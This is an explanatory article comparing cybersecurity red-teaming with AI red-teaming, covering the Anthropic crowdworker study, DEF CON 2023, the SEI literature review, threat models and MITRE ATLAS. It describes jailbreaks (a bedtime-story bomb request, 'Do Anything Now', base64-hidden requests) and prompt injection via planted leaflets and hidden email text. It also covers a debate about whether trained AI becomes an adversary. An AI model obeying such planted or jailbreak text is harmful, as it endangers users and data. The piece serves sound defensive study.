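# Cybersecurity red-teaming and AI safety testing: why they are separate and what each can take from the other

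## What red-teaming means in cybersecurity and in AI

Red-teaming is the practice of having one group play the opponent to test another group's plans or defences. The name comes from American war games of the Cold War. In cybersecurity, an organisation authorises a red team to attack its systems as a real intruder would, so that its defenders get better at protecting them. By 2022, AI developers were using the word for a different job, which was trying to make an AI model, such as the trained program behind a chatbot, behave in harmful, insecure or unintended ways.

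### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours used in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners kept the colours when the enemy became the Soviet Union. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US government, built games about nuclear-age politics. According to the history *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), one RAND division tried to represent the players in game-theory matrices but failed because it could not turn human behaviour into usable numbers. A rival version from RAND's social scientists became popular at universities and the State Department. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of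 "red team" to the 1960s, when it meant a group that modelled Soviet behaviour.

The term later came to cover much more than games. Micah Zenko interviewed more than 200 people for his book *Red Team*, and at its launch at the Council on Foreign Relations he explained the practice by saying that nobody can grade their own homework. He counted as red-teaming any simulation of an opponent, any group that argues against its own organisation's assumptions, and any "vulnerability probe". Such probes include the covert tests in which US government staff tried to carry fake guns and explosives through airport screening and succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. A reviewer for NDU Press (2017) warned that this usage is broader than the normal one. Zenko also described an aviation red team that in the 1990s got through airport security wherever it tried and reported this up the chain of command, but almost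 nothing changed.

Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency led the way, with independent teams that played the attacker against classified systems and reported what needed repair. Under the official US definition, in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a red team is a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security. Its purpose is to improve that security by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and which of the defenders' measures work.

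### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

Outsiders often confuse red-teaming with two more common services. Suppose a small mail-order pharmacy has a website where customers place orders, a dozen office laptops, and a prescription database that the laptops can reach but the public cannot.

A vulnerability scan is the cheapest check the pharmacy can buy. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* explains that a scanning tool identifies the operating system and main programs on each machine and matches them against a database of known flaws. The pharmacy receives a list of the matches and might learn that its web server lacks a security update, but nobody has tried to break in.

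In a penetration test, authorised testers look for as many flaws as they can within a fixed scope and exploit them to prove which ones matter. A red team starts from a goal, such as copying a pharmacy's prescription database, and takes whatever route a thief would take. According to Mani (2022), in *Strengthening Cybersecurity With Red Team Engagements*, a penetration test aims to find and exploit vulnerabilities, while a red team tests whether the organisation detects an attack and responds to it. A red team that gets in by one route may leave other flaws untouched, but it has still done its job if the pharmacy learns that nobody noticed the attack.

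Penetration testing and red-teaming overlap. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) describes "covert" tests, which senior management approves but the IT staff don't know about. A covert penetration test also measures how staff react, so whether it is called red-teaming depends mostly on whether the testers are imitating a particular kind of attacker.

### The stages of an engagement

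Suppose the pharmacy hires a red team. The pharmacy is then the host, meaning the organisation under test. It and the red team first agree on rules of engagement, a signed document that sets the targets, limits, duration and permissions. The document also states who is legally responsible if the website goes down, a point Mani stresses.

The team then does reconnaissance, gathering what any outsider could find, such as staff names, the pattern of the company's email addresses and the internet addresses it uses. Next, it scans to see which machines respond and what services they run. A port scan finds only these services. To find a weakness, NIST points out, the tester has to compare the version of each service with lists of known vulnerable versions, or run a vulnerability scanner that does so. In this example, the vulnerability analysis finds that the ordering website's server is out of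 date.

The team then exploits the flaw and gains control of the web server, but it has not yet reached any prescriptions. To get to them, it looks for a stored password or an overly broad permission that lets it move from the server to a laptop and from the laptop to the database. Once there, it stops or takes only what the rules allow. It then writes a report listing the routes it tried and when, the tools it used, the flaws it exploited, the data it could take, and the changes the pharmacy should make.

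In 2023 the red team of CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, spent about eight months testing a large federal organisation, imitating a hostile state without warning the defenders. It entered through an unpatched web server and took over that part of the network, but could get no further. It found a second way in by sending an employee a deceptive email. There it found a file of passwords left behind by a former employee, gained control of the main office network, and moved into partner organisations through the trust links between them. The defenders noticed none of this, even when a bug in one of the team's tools sent eight gigabytes of traffic through the network in an afternoon. The red team spent the last three months working with the defenders on what they had missed. A scan could have found the missing update, but it could not have shown that the organisation's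 alarms were useless.

### How the word reached AI

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) urged AI researchers to learn from computer security and listed red teaming among the practices to explore, along with secure hardware and the responsible disclosure of flaws. They were concerned with criminals, propagandists and hostile states who would deliberately use AI systems to cause harm or exploit weaknesses in them. They distinguished this from AI safety, which they described as the effort to make systems achieve their intended goals without causing unintended harm.

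Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, also co-wrote a 2022 study at the AI developer Anthropic, and by then the meaning of "red-teaming" had changed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines it as probing a language model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. This definition does not include a host, a network, or a defender who might notice an attack.

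Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in conversations on topics of their choosing. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it too subjective to settle in advance, and relied on the workers' choices instead. They then used these choices to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness, and used the scores to build safer versions of the first model. The test results therefore fed directly into the repair, a much closer connection than the usual one between a security report and a patch.

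The workers produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Only the models trained further on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew larger. Models that were merely given examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct were no more resistant than plain ones, although this method had looked effective in the same group's earlier tests, which used fixed questions. That is a good argument for adversarial testing, because the weakness appeared only when people attacked the models. The most resistant type generated sixteen replies and offered the two least harmful, and it tended to stay harmless by giving evasive answers. The sample also has an obvious weakness, because about 50 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, so the data mostly record what those few people thought of trying.

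Crowds are one of several sources for the prompts. Researchers had already begun to use one language model to write attacks on another, with software to flag the offensive replies. AI developers also bring in specialists, in national security for example, and sometimes give them a version of the model without its safeguards so they can judge what the model would enable a malicious user to do. This last practice, called capability elicitation, has no close counterpart in the pharmacy's engagement.

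### Models, systems and two kinds of harm

A model is the trained program alone. An AI system is the model together with the software, data, tools, permissions and people around it. If the pharmacy adds a chat assistant to its website, the model probably comes from an outside developer. The system also includes the drug leaflets the assistant reads, its access to customers' orders, and the pharmacist who is supposed to check its answers.

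Two attacks come up constantly in AI testing. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The wording can be very simple. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* the example is a user who asks for bomb-making instructions as a bedtime story of the kind a grandmother used to tell. Prompt injection is text planted in material that the model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given the instruction. With a jailbreak the person typing is the attacker. With prompt injection the person typing may be the victim, and the attacker may have edited a web page weeks before. (Usage varies, and some writers apply "prompt injection" to hostile instructions that a user types in directly.)

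People in the field usually sort such problems into safety, meaning harm that the system does, and security, meaning harm that an attacker does to the system or through it. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes a visitor who typed "good nurses" into an image generator and got pictures unfit for the workplace. This is a safety failure, because nobody was attacking the system. Stealing a copy of a developer's model is purely a security failure. But some cases are both. If someone plants a sentence in a leaflet that a pharmacy's AI assistant reads, and the assistant then tells a patient to take ten times the proper dose, an outsider has subverted the system and the system has given dangerous medical advice to a person who asked an honest question. A security team would look for how the sentence got in, while a safety team would ask why the model recommended that dose, and the patient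 could still be at risk if only one team fixed its part of the problem.

Writers disagree about whether safety includes misuse. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, includes misuse by users, whereas Brundage and colleagues exclude intentional misuse. A jailbreak is therefore mainly a safety matter in CSET's usage, while Brundage and colleagues would class a criminal's jailbreak as a malicious use.

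Practitioners and researchers also disagree about what AI red teams should test. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), describes its work as going beyond model tests to imitate real attacks on complete systems, which is close to the security meaning. Majumdar and colleagues think this approach is rare, and complain that most AI red-teaming looks for flaws in the model and neglects the product, the users and the organisation around it. They also want red teams to question a project before anyone has built it, including whether it needs AI at all. This goes further than most security professionals would, and is closer to Zenko's broad sense of red-teaming than to a simulated break-in.

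### Was DEF CON 2023 red-teaming?

The AI meaning reached the general public in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran a contest there with White House support. Mislove (2023), writing on behalf of the White House science office in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it as the first public assessment of its kind. The contest had 2,244 participants, according to the organisers' release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They tested language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Each person had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

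In one task, players had to extract a fictitious credit card number, and in another they had to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list a task in which the model played a company's systems administrator and the player, as an employee, had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. In another, the player had to get the model to claim to be a licensed therapist or a legal adviser.

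The contest meets the NIST definition on authority, because the developers supplied their models for the purpose. It does poorly on the adversary, because only some of the tasks involve one. The credit card and administrator tasks have a recognisable attacker with something to gain, but when a chatbot poses as a therapist, there is no attacker and the person at risk is the user. The contest fails on the defenders, because players reached the models through a testing platform built by another company, Scale AI. They attacked no developer's network or finished product, and there were no security staff whose alertness anyone could measure. In security terms this was a capture-the-flag contest, a hacker competition with points for each solved puzzle, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) calls it one. CSET reported that some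 experts think prompt hacking resembles stress-testing software more than it resembles cyber red-teaming, and that some of the organisers admitted the term was ambiguous.

Part of the contest would count as red-teaming under the looser definition in the University at Albany's glossary (2019), which covers any activity that simulates an adversary's decisions or behaviour, as long as someone measures the results and uses them to improve defences. The administrator task meets that definition if the developers used the transcripts, but the therapist task does not. The organisers seem to have recognised the format's limits, because the following year's contest imitated a realistic evaluation of a language model and was less flashy and more procedural, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024).

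### One name for many practices

Feffer and colleagues compared six public cases: DEF CON, Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, and Anthropic's of two versions of Claude. All five authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University, one of them at its Software Engineering Institute, which published its own literature review in 2025.

The red-teaming cases had little in common beyond the name. Some developers wanted an answer to a specific question, such as whether a model created risks to national security, but more of them asked testers to look for "harmful" behaviour in general. The testers were hand-picked experts in some cases, crowds in others, and other language models in one. Crowds worked through an ordinary connection to the model for 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. People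 with half an hour kept returning to topics where they could easily get a bad answer, so harder topics may have gone untested. Examples of bad behaviour were published in only half of the cases, and only Ganguli and colleagues released their full set of attacks. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to hold the model back.

Research papers showed the same spread. Among 104 of them, Feffer and colleagues found 69 that dealt only with outputs whose harmfulness people dispute, such as hate speech or violent images, and 19 that dealt only with outputs nobody would defend, such as leaked private data. The count alone does not establish their conclusion that researchers put too much effort into the disputed kind. They class bomb-making instructions as disputed because the information is available elsewhere and may be acceptable in context, but a developer could reasonably worry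 more about those instructions than about a leaked telephone number.

A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. It did not specify who should do the testing, what access they should have, what they should report or what had to happen afterwards. A company could have satisfied that wording with months of expert work or an afternoon of casual prompting. Feffer and colleagues' main warning is that offering red-teaming on such terms as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures onlookers without protecting them. They relied only on public documents and grant that companies may do more rigorous work in private. They also do not dismiss the practice, because in all six cases the testers found harmful behaviour that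 more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But a customer or regulator who reads that a model "has undergone red-teaming" cannot tell which of these exercises took place.

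## How separate the two communities are, and why

The main evidence that cyber and AI red teams work apart comes from a 2025 paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* Anusha Sinha and six co-authors reviewed 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming, and compared the two sets by which stages of a security engagement each paper covered.

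### What the SEI counted

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main results later that year. Attacks on AI components appeared in every AI paper and no cyber paper. No AI paper reported scanning, vulnerability analysis, the exploitation of conventional software, or pre-engagement work, when testers and host agree on scope and rules. The reviewers concluded that the two groups work mostly independently, with their own researchers, conferences and resources.

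Suppose both groups tested the pharmacy's website and did only what these papers describe. The AI testers would type messages into the chat assistant but would not look for the out-of-date web server behind it. The security team would find the server and try to break into the prescription database, but it would not test the assistant, even though the assistant can read customers' orders.

Adversa AI, a security vendor, gives more figures in its summary of the review, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*. It says that 93 of 99 AI papers used only direct prompts, and that 8 reported responsible disclosure (telling the developer about a flaw so that it can be fixed). These numbers fit the general picture, but the summary is careless. It gives the share of jailbreaking attacks as 85 per cent in one place, but elsewhere counts all 93 papers as jailbreaking, which would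 be 94 per cent.

### Papers and practice

Some of the contrast probably comes from how the papers were sorted. Any paper about attacking a language model counts as an AI paper, even if the writer works in a security team, so the cyber set was never likely to contain many such attacks. The stages missing from the AI papers are better evidence of a real difference, since an author who attacks a model could also describe a scan of the server it runs on. But the missing stages aren't a sign of carelessness in a laboratory study where a researcher downloads a model and attacks it on their own computer, because there is no host to negotiate with and no network to scan.

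Some of the contact between the fields is also hard to see because it isn't called "red-teaming." Academic security researchers have attacked machine-learning models for years, and Sinha and colleagues cite several examples from security conferences: a 2016 paper on copying a model through its public interface, a 2017 paper on determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and a 2021 paper on extracting that data from a language model. None of the three has "red-teaming" in its title, so a review of red-teaming papers could miss such work. But the writers were mostly researchers, and professional teams that break into company networks may never have read these papers.

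Published papers are also a poor guide to what companies do. Companies that hire people to break into their systems seldom want the reports made public, and governments classify much of their own work. The work that companies have published appears to mix the two fields more than the review suggests. In January 2025 Microsoft described how its AI red team found a server-side request forgery, a conventional flaw that lets an attacker send requests through someone else's server, in an AI application for processing video. Before Microsoft released Bing Chat, dozens of security and responsible-AI experts spent hundreds of hours attacking it together. But the work was still partly divided. According to Microsoft, the responsible-AI experts had tested the underlying GPT-4 model, and the security experts joined once there was a product.

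Security researchers were also paying attention to AI. *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) discusses how language models could help both red teams and the "blue teams" that defend against them, for example by simulating adversaries or detecting threats. The obvious appeal of a language model to a security team is that it saves work, and a team can use one every day without ever thinking to attack the one its client has installed.

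The claim that the two communities have separate researchers and conferences needs different evidence from the stages of an engagement, which show what people do. Two groups can work differently and still read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. Counts of shared authors, citations or job moves would test the claim directly, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* offers none and relies on the review.

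In October 2026 OWASP, a non-profit best known for its guides to web security, released the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*. The manual's eight phases start with planning and reconnaissance and end with reporting and remediation, so it includes much of what the SEI found missing. AI testers who want a security-style procedure can now find one, though its publication doesn't show that anyone follows it.

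### Different questions from the start

The SEI's review describes a gap but doesn't explain it. The simplest explanation is that the two groups set out to answer different questions. A cyber red team asks whether an intruder could get in and whether anyone would notice. Sinha and colleagues point out that it is mainly concerned with harm to the organisation, such as lost money or reputation. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked what their model could be induced to say, and they wanted to protect users and the public.

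Microsoft began with separate groups for AI security and harmful output. Ray, in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (2024), recounts that Ram Shankar Siva Kumar set up the company's AI red team in 2018 with cybersecurity experts, on the usual security model. At the same time, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers who studied whether generative AI could harm people, either because someone intended it or because developers had overlooked faults. The two groups later merged and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. The article is Microsoft's own account and makes the merger sound easy, but it shows that even in a firm with a large security staff, the work on harmful output began outside that staff.

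Security professionals also had an earlier chance to take an interest in AI. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (2025), Siva Kumar writes that academics had been warning since 2002 that AI systems were not built with security in mind. Researchers later tricked an image-recognition system into labelling a panda as a gibbon. He says people in industry were unconcerned because they did not think the principle applied to their own systems. By the time chatbots made the problem hard to ignore, AI developers had started testing in their own way.

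### Training, conferences and money

The skills differ too. A penetration tester needs to know networks, operating systems and common software mistakes. Someone who tests a chatbot for bad medical advice needs to know how distressed people talk and which advice is dangerous. Gavin Klondike, a panellist quoted in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming*, calls AI red-teaming "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it covers safety, ethics and the behaviour of the system. Majumdar and colleagues complain that it is too narrow. Both can be right, because AI testers consider more kinds of harm than security testers do but usually attack fewer parts of the system.

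Researchers in the two communities publish in different places. Feffer and colleagues presented their comparison of public red-teaming cases at a conference on AI, ethics and society. *Attack Atlas*, in which practitioners complain that growing academic interest has produced little guidance for people testing real products, appeared through NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A security professional would be unlikely to attend either. But Majumdar and colleagues published at the 2025 Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security, which exists to bring the two subjects together. These papers are too few to show how often such overlap occurs.

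The evidence on funding is weaker still. The US Department of Defense paid for the SEI's work, while Anthropic ran its 2022 study in-house, on its own models. Funding could plausibly explain the separation, since a defence ministry would naturally care about intruders and a developer about its product's output, but two examples are not enough to establish that.

### What counts as a good result

A cyber red team succeeds when it reaches its target, or when the client learns something from watching it try. Much academic work on jailbreaks instead measures attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Sinha and colleagues relay the criticism that researchers chase small gains in this number without asking what harm would follow, or whether the attacker could have found the same information with a web search. One of the works they cite is Javier Rando's essay *Do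 not write that jailbreak paper*.

Universities reward novelty, and a new attack is easier to publish than the tenth use of an old one. Researchers have developed programs that generate odd strings of characters which, added to the end of a forbidden request, can make a model comply. In an SC Media column, Siva Kumar reports that his team searched forums where people trade jailbreaks, including ones on Reddit and Discord, and found none of these strings. The team did find "Do Anything Now", a prompt that anyone can copy and paste, everywhere. Serious criminals may not post their methods on Reddit, so some may still use the strings, but the search suggests that much of the published research is about attacks that ordinary troublemakers don't need.

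Security testers generally try the easy routes first because real intruders do. CISA's red team got into one organisation through an unpatched web server. The organisation needed to know this, even though the finding would be useless as a contribution to computer science.

### Fifteen testers in China

The way companies organise the work may also keep the groups apart. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions and the other 15 for the main study. Of those 15 people, six worked inside companies, five did research at universities, two worked for independent testing firms and two worked on government projects. The interviews lasted 46 minutes on average.

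The interviewees disagreed about what their job was. One at an outsourcing firm gave a definition any security team would recognise, "simulating adversarial hackers to discover the problems in networks or systems". A risk-management expert compared the work to moderating internet content. He had tested a government chatbot using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor public opinion, and had written prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a large social media company, a team of four divided a similar list among themselves and discussed only the keywords on it. This work doesn't require an understanding of networks, and people who have one would probably not stay long.

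Many of the testers were also junior. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year of red-teaming experience. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior defending engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Junior testers are poorly placed to introduce methods from another profession, or to insist on them when a manager objects. Eleven of the 15 testers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the existing ones, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

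Some managers objected to red-teaming. Eleven interviewees said that testing began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding meant expensive rework. One boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team, testing weather-prediction software, got into its backend and paused the sensors that fed the AI. Managers had earlier liked the team's fake disaster reports and thought they might be useful for social media promotion. Once they understood what the attack meant, they were furious and ordered it to stop.

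The weather case matters for the SEI's finding because the testers broke into the system by conventional means, and none of the 99 AI papers in the SEI's review reported anything similar. Such an attack would never reach a journal if the company wanted to prevent publication.

Ren and colleagues did not set out to study the split between AI safety testing and security, so their interviews only suggest how it might persist. Their sample also leans towards people who deal with harmful content, because they excluded two people who tested AI for textile factories, work that concerned faulty textiles and not harm to users. The government keyword lists may be more typical of China than of other countries. Some of the problems also occur in security, where testers are often called in just before a launch and find that nobody wants to hear bad news.

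### Why Microsoft started again

Siva Kumar's column also contains the best argument that the separation has a technical cause. By 2022 his team had published its procedures, its tools and a list of the ways AI systems fail. Then it got access to GPT-4, before the public release of ChatGPT, and found that none of this worked. "In essence, we had to start all over again," he writes. The team had to reconsider how to attack such a system, who would want to, and what damage they could do.

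The new attackers included children who like to swear and malicious adults with no technical skill. The new harms included instructions for turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol and bad advice to someone grieving for a pet. The team needed people who knew about bioweapons or psychology to judge these harms. It also needed people who knew other languages and cultures, and its members came to speak 17 languages between them.

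Microsoft's experience is a good reason to add new specialists to a security team, but a much weaker reason to keep the security team out of AI testing. That a team founded by security experts had to start again seems to support those who think AI testing is a different profession, but the tools that failed in 2022 were made for attacking earlier AI systems. Siva Kumar does not say that ordinary hacking skills had stopped working, and in the same column he writes that "traditional security exploits still rule". He also reports that attackers can use jailbreaks to delete tables from a database, a harm any security team would recognise.

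### Where the two fields have met

The two fields were in contact well before the SEI published its review. The US National Academies held a workshop on language models and cybersecurity on August 31 and September 1, 2023, alongside a meeting of their Forum on Cyber Resilience (National Academies, *Large Language Models and Cybersecurity*, 2024). A more substantial collaboration began in 2023, when OpenAI asked the SEI for help judging what language models could do in security work because the company wanted to understand how safe its models were. The following year, three SEI researchers and two from OpenAI published *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks*.

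SEI and OpenAI started from the view that exam questions are a poor test of whether a model can do cybersecurity work. An early study had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well on a common penetration-testing exam. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity*, their paper proposes testing models as one would test a person, on textbook, practical and applied knowledge. Practical knowledge includes solving a self-contained security problem, while applied knowledge means choosing the steps toward a larger goal in an open-ended situation. In 2024, software could already generate enough questions to test textbook knowledge, but no tools existed to generate enough realistic scenarios for the other two.

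The paper makes 14 recommendations. One, which OODA Loop reproduces, is that evaluators should make clear whether they are measuring what a model can do or how much risk it creates. To judge risk, they need a threat model, which states explicitly who might attack, with what aims and resources, and what they could damage. This is basic practice in security, and OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper that recommends it. Shing-hon Lau, one of the SEI authors, added that researchers should stop evaluating the model by itself and look at the larger system that contains it, or at what people can do with its help.

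So people in the two fields were able to work together, and the developer had asked first. But the paper is mainly about AI as a tool for security work, the part of AI that already interested security researchers. It doesn't show that anyone was attacking AI products the way a cyber red team would.

Since then, there have been more attempts to connect the two communities. In *AI Red Teaming*, CISA advises AI evaluators to learn from more than four decades of software testing and avoid "reinventing the wheel", which suggests that some of them don't yet do this. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) announced an alliance between Microsoft, universities and outside researchers, which could bring academic attacks closer to real products.

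### Does AI safety need a "security mindset"?

Some AI safety researchers had been urging each other to think like security professionals since before ChatGPT existed. They were concerned less with hackers than with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for this way of thinking in MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In it, a security professional called Coral tries to persuade Amber, a philanthropist, that security needs to be a separate topic in computer science.

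"Ordinary paranoia" means thinking of attacks and blocking each one. Yudkowsky thinks this is not enough, because a designer can go on finding and patching holes forever. *Security Mindset*, a short guide to the idea, explains that a secure design needs a positive argument for its safety, resting on as few assumptions as possible, each very certain. For example, a pharmacy could keep its customers' passwords in a file and guard the file more and more carefully. If it instead stored only scrambled versions that are very hard to turn back into passwords, it would depend less heavily on nobody stealing the file.

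In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky applies the idea to AI. Just as a security engineer has to expect intelligent opponents who will look for any flaw in a defence, a designer of very advanced AI has to expect a system that may be cleverer than its designers and may pursue its goal in ways they never imagined. He grants that the tasks differ because the AI designer is trying to avoid creating an opponent. The sequel to the dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that the mindset matters most for a very new kind of system, whose builders have to invent their own best practices, whereas a careful person building a simple website can look up the usual precautions.

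Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, rejects the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that deep learning (the method behind today's language models) is not analogous to computer security, so lessons from one field may mislead people in the other. One obvious difference is that a single wrong character can stop an ordinary program from running, whereas a neural network often works nearly as well after small changes to the numbers inside it.

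Pope's other arguments help explain his confidence. Yudkowsky worries that a system trained to predict people's preferences might try to make those preferences easier to predict. Pope replies that this confuses what a system does with what it wants, since a model can make predictions without caring whether they are easy. He also rejects Yudkowsky's comparison of training with evolution, because evolution shaped human beings only indirectly, through their genes, while developers train the whole model directly. If he is right, training is unlikely to produce an opponent that looks for holes in its developers' precautions, and a method designed for opponents would be the wrong one.

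The disagreement is therefore mostly about what training produces, and experience in computer security can't settle that. Pope's objection also doesn't apply when a criminal writes a jailbreak or plants an instruction in a web page. The opponent is then human, whether or not the model is also an adversary, so security professionals' habits apply directly. If Yudkowsky is right, a red team of either kind that finds no holes has shown very little, because it may not have thought of the attack that works.

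## Who the attacker is and which route they take

A red team can't try every attack, so it has to decide which attackers to imitate. Security teams record that decision in a threat model, which has six parts when complete. The actor is the person or group who attacks, and the aim is what they hope to gain. Access is what they can reach when they start, such as a public website or an employee's login. Resources are their money, time, skill and tools. The asset is what they have to get at, and the loss is the harm done if they succeed.

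Two threat models for the pharmacy might look like this:

| | Extortion gang | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group that attacks small health firms | Someone with a grudge against a drug's maker |
| Aim | A ransom | To make the drug look dangerous |
| Access | The public website and staff email addresses | A web page with a drug leaflet that the chat assistant reads |
| Resources | Several people, ready-made tools, weeks of time | One evening and no technical skill |
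| Asset | The prescription database | The assistant's answers about doses |
| Loss | Customers' records become public | A patient takes the wrong dose |

A team that imitates the gang needs to know about networks. But the saboteur never touches the pharmacy's network. A team that imitated only the gang could truthfully report that it had failed to break into the network, while the assistant went on giving out dangerous doses.

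CSET gives a similar example of a bank that hires people to test its vault. If the bank worries about burglars, it might give the testers lockpicks and rope. If it worries about con artists, it might give them personnel files. Lockpicks would hinder a tester who is trying to charm a branch employee. CSET also applies the term "threat model" to cases with no attacker, such as when a chatbot gives someone false legal advice and they are fined for following it.

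### From threat intelligence to an imitation attack

Cyber red teams rarely have to invent an attacker, because companies and governments share threat intelligence, meaning information about who has attacked whom and how. In adversary emulation, as Sinha and colleagues describe it, red teams use this information to model the goals, resources and habits of a particular group or type of attacker, and then attack as that attacker would.

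Suppose several health firms have reported break-ins by the same gang. The gang emails a fake invoice, steals a password from the laptop of whoever opens it, uses the password to reach the customer database, copies the data overnight and demands money. The pharmacy's red team carries out a harmless version of each step in the same order, checking each time whether anyone noticed. If the first alarm goes off when the data is copied, the pharmacy has missed three earlier chances to stop the attack.

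Red teams can describe such steps in the vocabulary of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2026) calls it "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as getting in or moving to another machine. A technique is a way of completing that stage, and a procedure is the exact series of steps. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 178 groups of attackers in the October edition's section on company networks.

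MITRE's counterpart for attacks on AI systems is ATLAS. The evidence behind its entries is more mixed, so since September 2025 MITRE has graded each technique by the evidence for it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. A team that wants to imitate known criminals can therefore leave out techniques that have worked only in research.

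ATLAS is growing quickly. The September 2025 edition had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, while a later count by EC-Council, a security training company, gives 170 techniques and 57 case studies. If the 170 includes sub-techniques, the total has risen by about half. Many of the additions concern AI agents, which take actions for their users. In February, MITRE (2026) analysed threats to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can clear an inbox and send emails. MITRE looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on, because blocking one could close several routes.

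Ready-made playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems are only beginning to appear. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes some whose first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. As of May 2026, MITRE had not yet released the code to the public.

### The SEI's complaint about AI testing

Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often skip all this. They object that testers chase higher attack success rates, attack the model while ignoring easier routes to the same end, and don't specify who the attacker is. Suppose a tester reports that an odd prompt makes the pharmacy's assistant reveal another customer's order in 60 per cent of attempts. The pharmacy still doesn't know who would send such a prompt, or whether that person could get the same information by phoning and pretending to be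 the customer.

The SEI's team recommends that AI red teams write down a threat model in as much detail as possible and stick to it. Red teams should also build profiles of likely attackers from threat intelligence and records of activity on the system, and update them often. Finally, they should prioritize the flaws that carry the highest risk and that someone is most likely to exploit. At the pharmacy, this might mean testing the telephone line before the assistant.

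Microsoft's red team already does roughly this. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team records the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. In one example, a scammer sends an email with hidden text that tells an AI assistant to show its user a malicious link. The actor is the scammer, and the weakness is that language models have difficulty distinguishing instructions from the material they are reading. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data.

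By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It advises others to start with the impact and work backwards to the routes an attacker could take. The model's abilities also narrow the choice of routes to test. Large models can often decode base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, so an attacker can hide a forbidden request in it. Testing this trick on a small model that cannot decode base64 would waste time.

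In one operation, Microsoft's testers used prompts in a language rare in training data to help identify functions inside the application. They then used planted instructions to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. A test that only counted how often the model refused bad requests would probably have missed this attack, because the damage came from what the surrounding software allowed.

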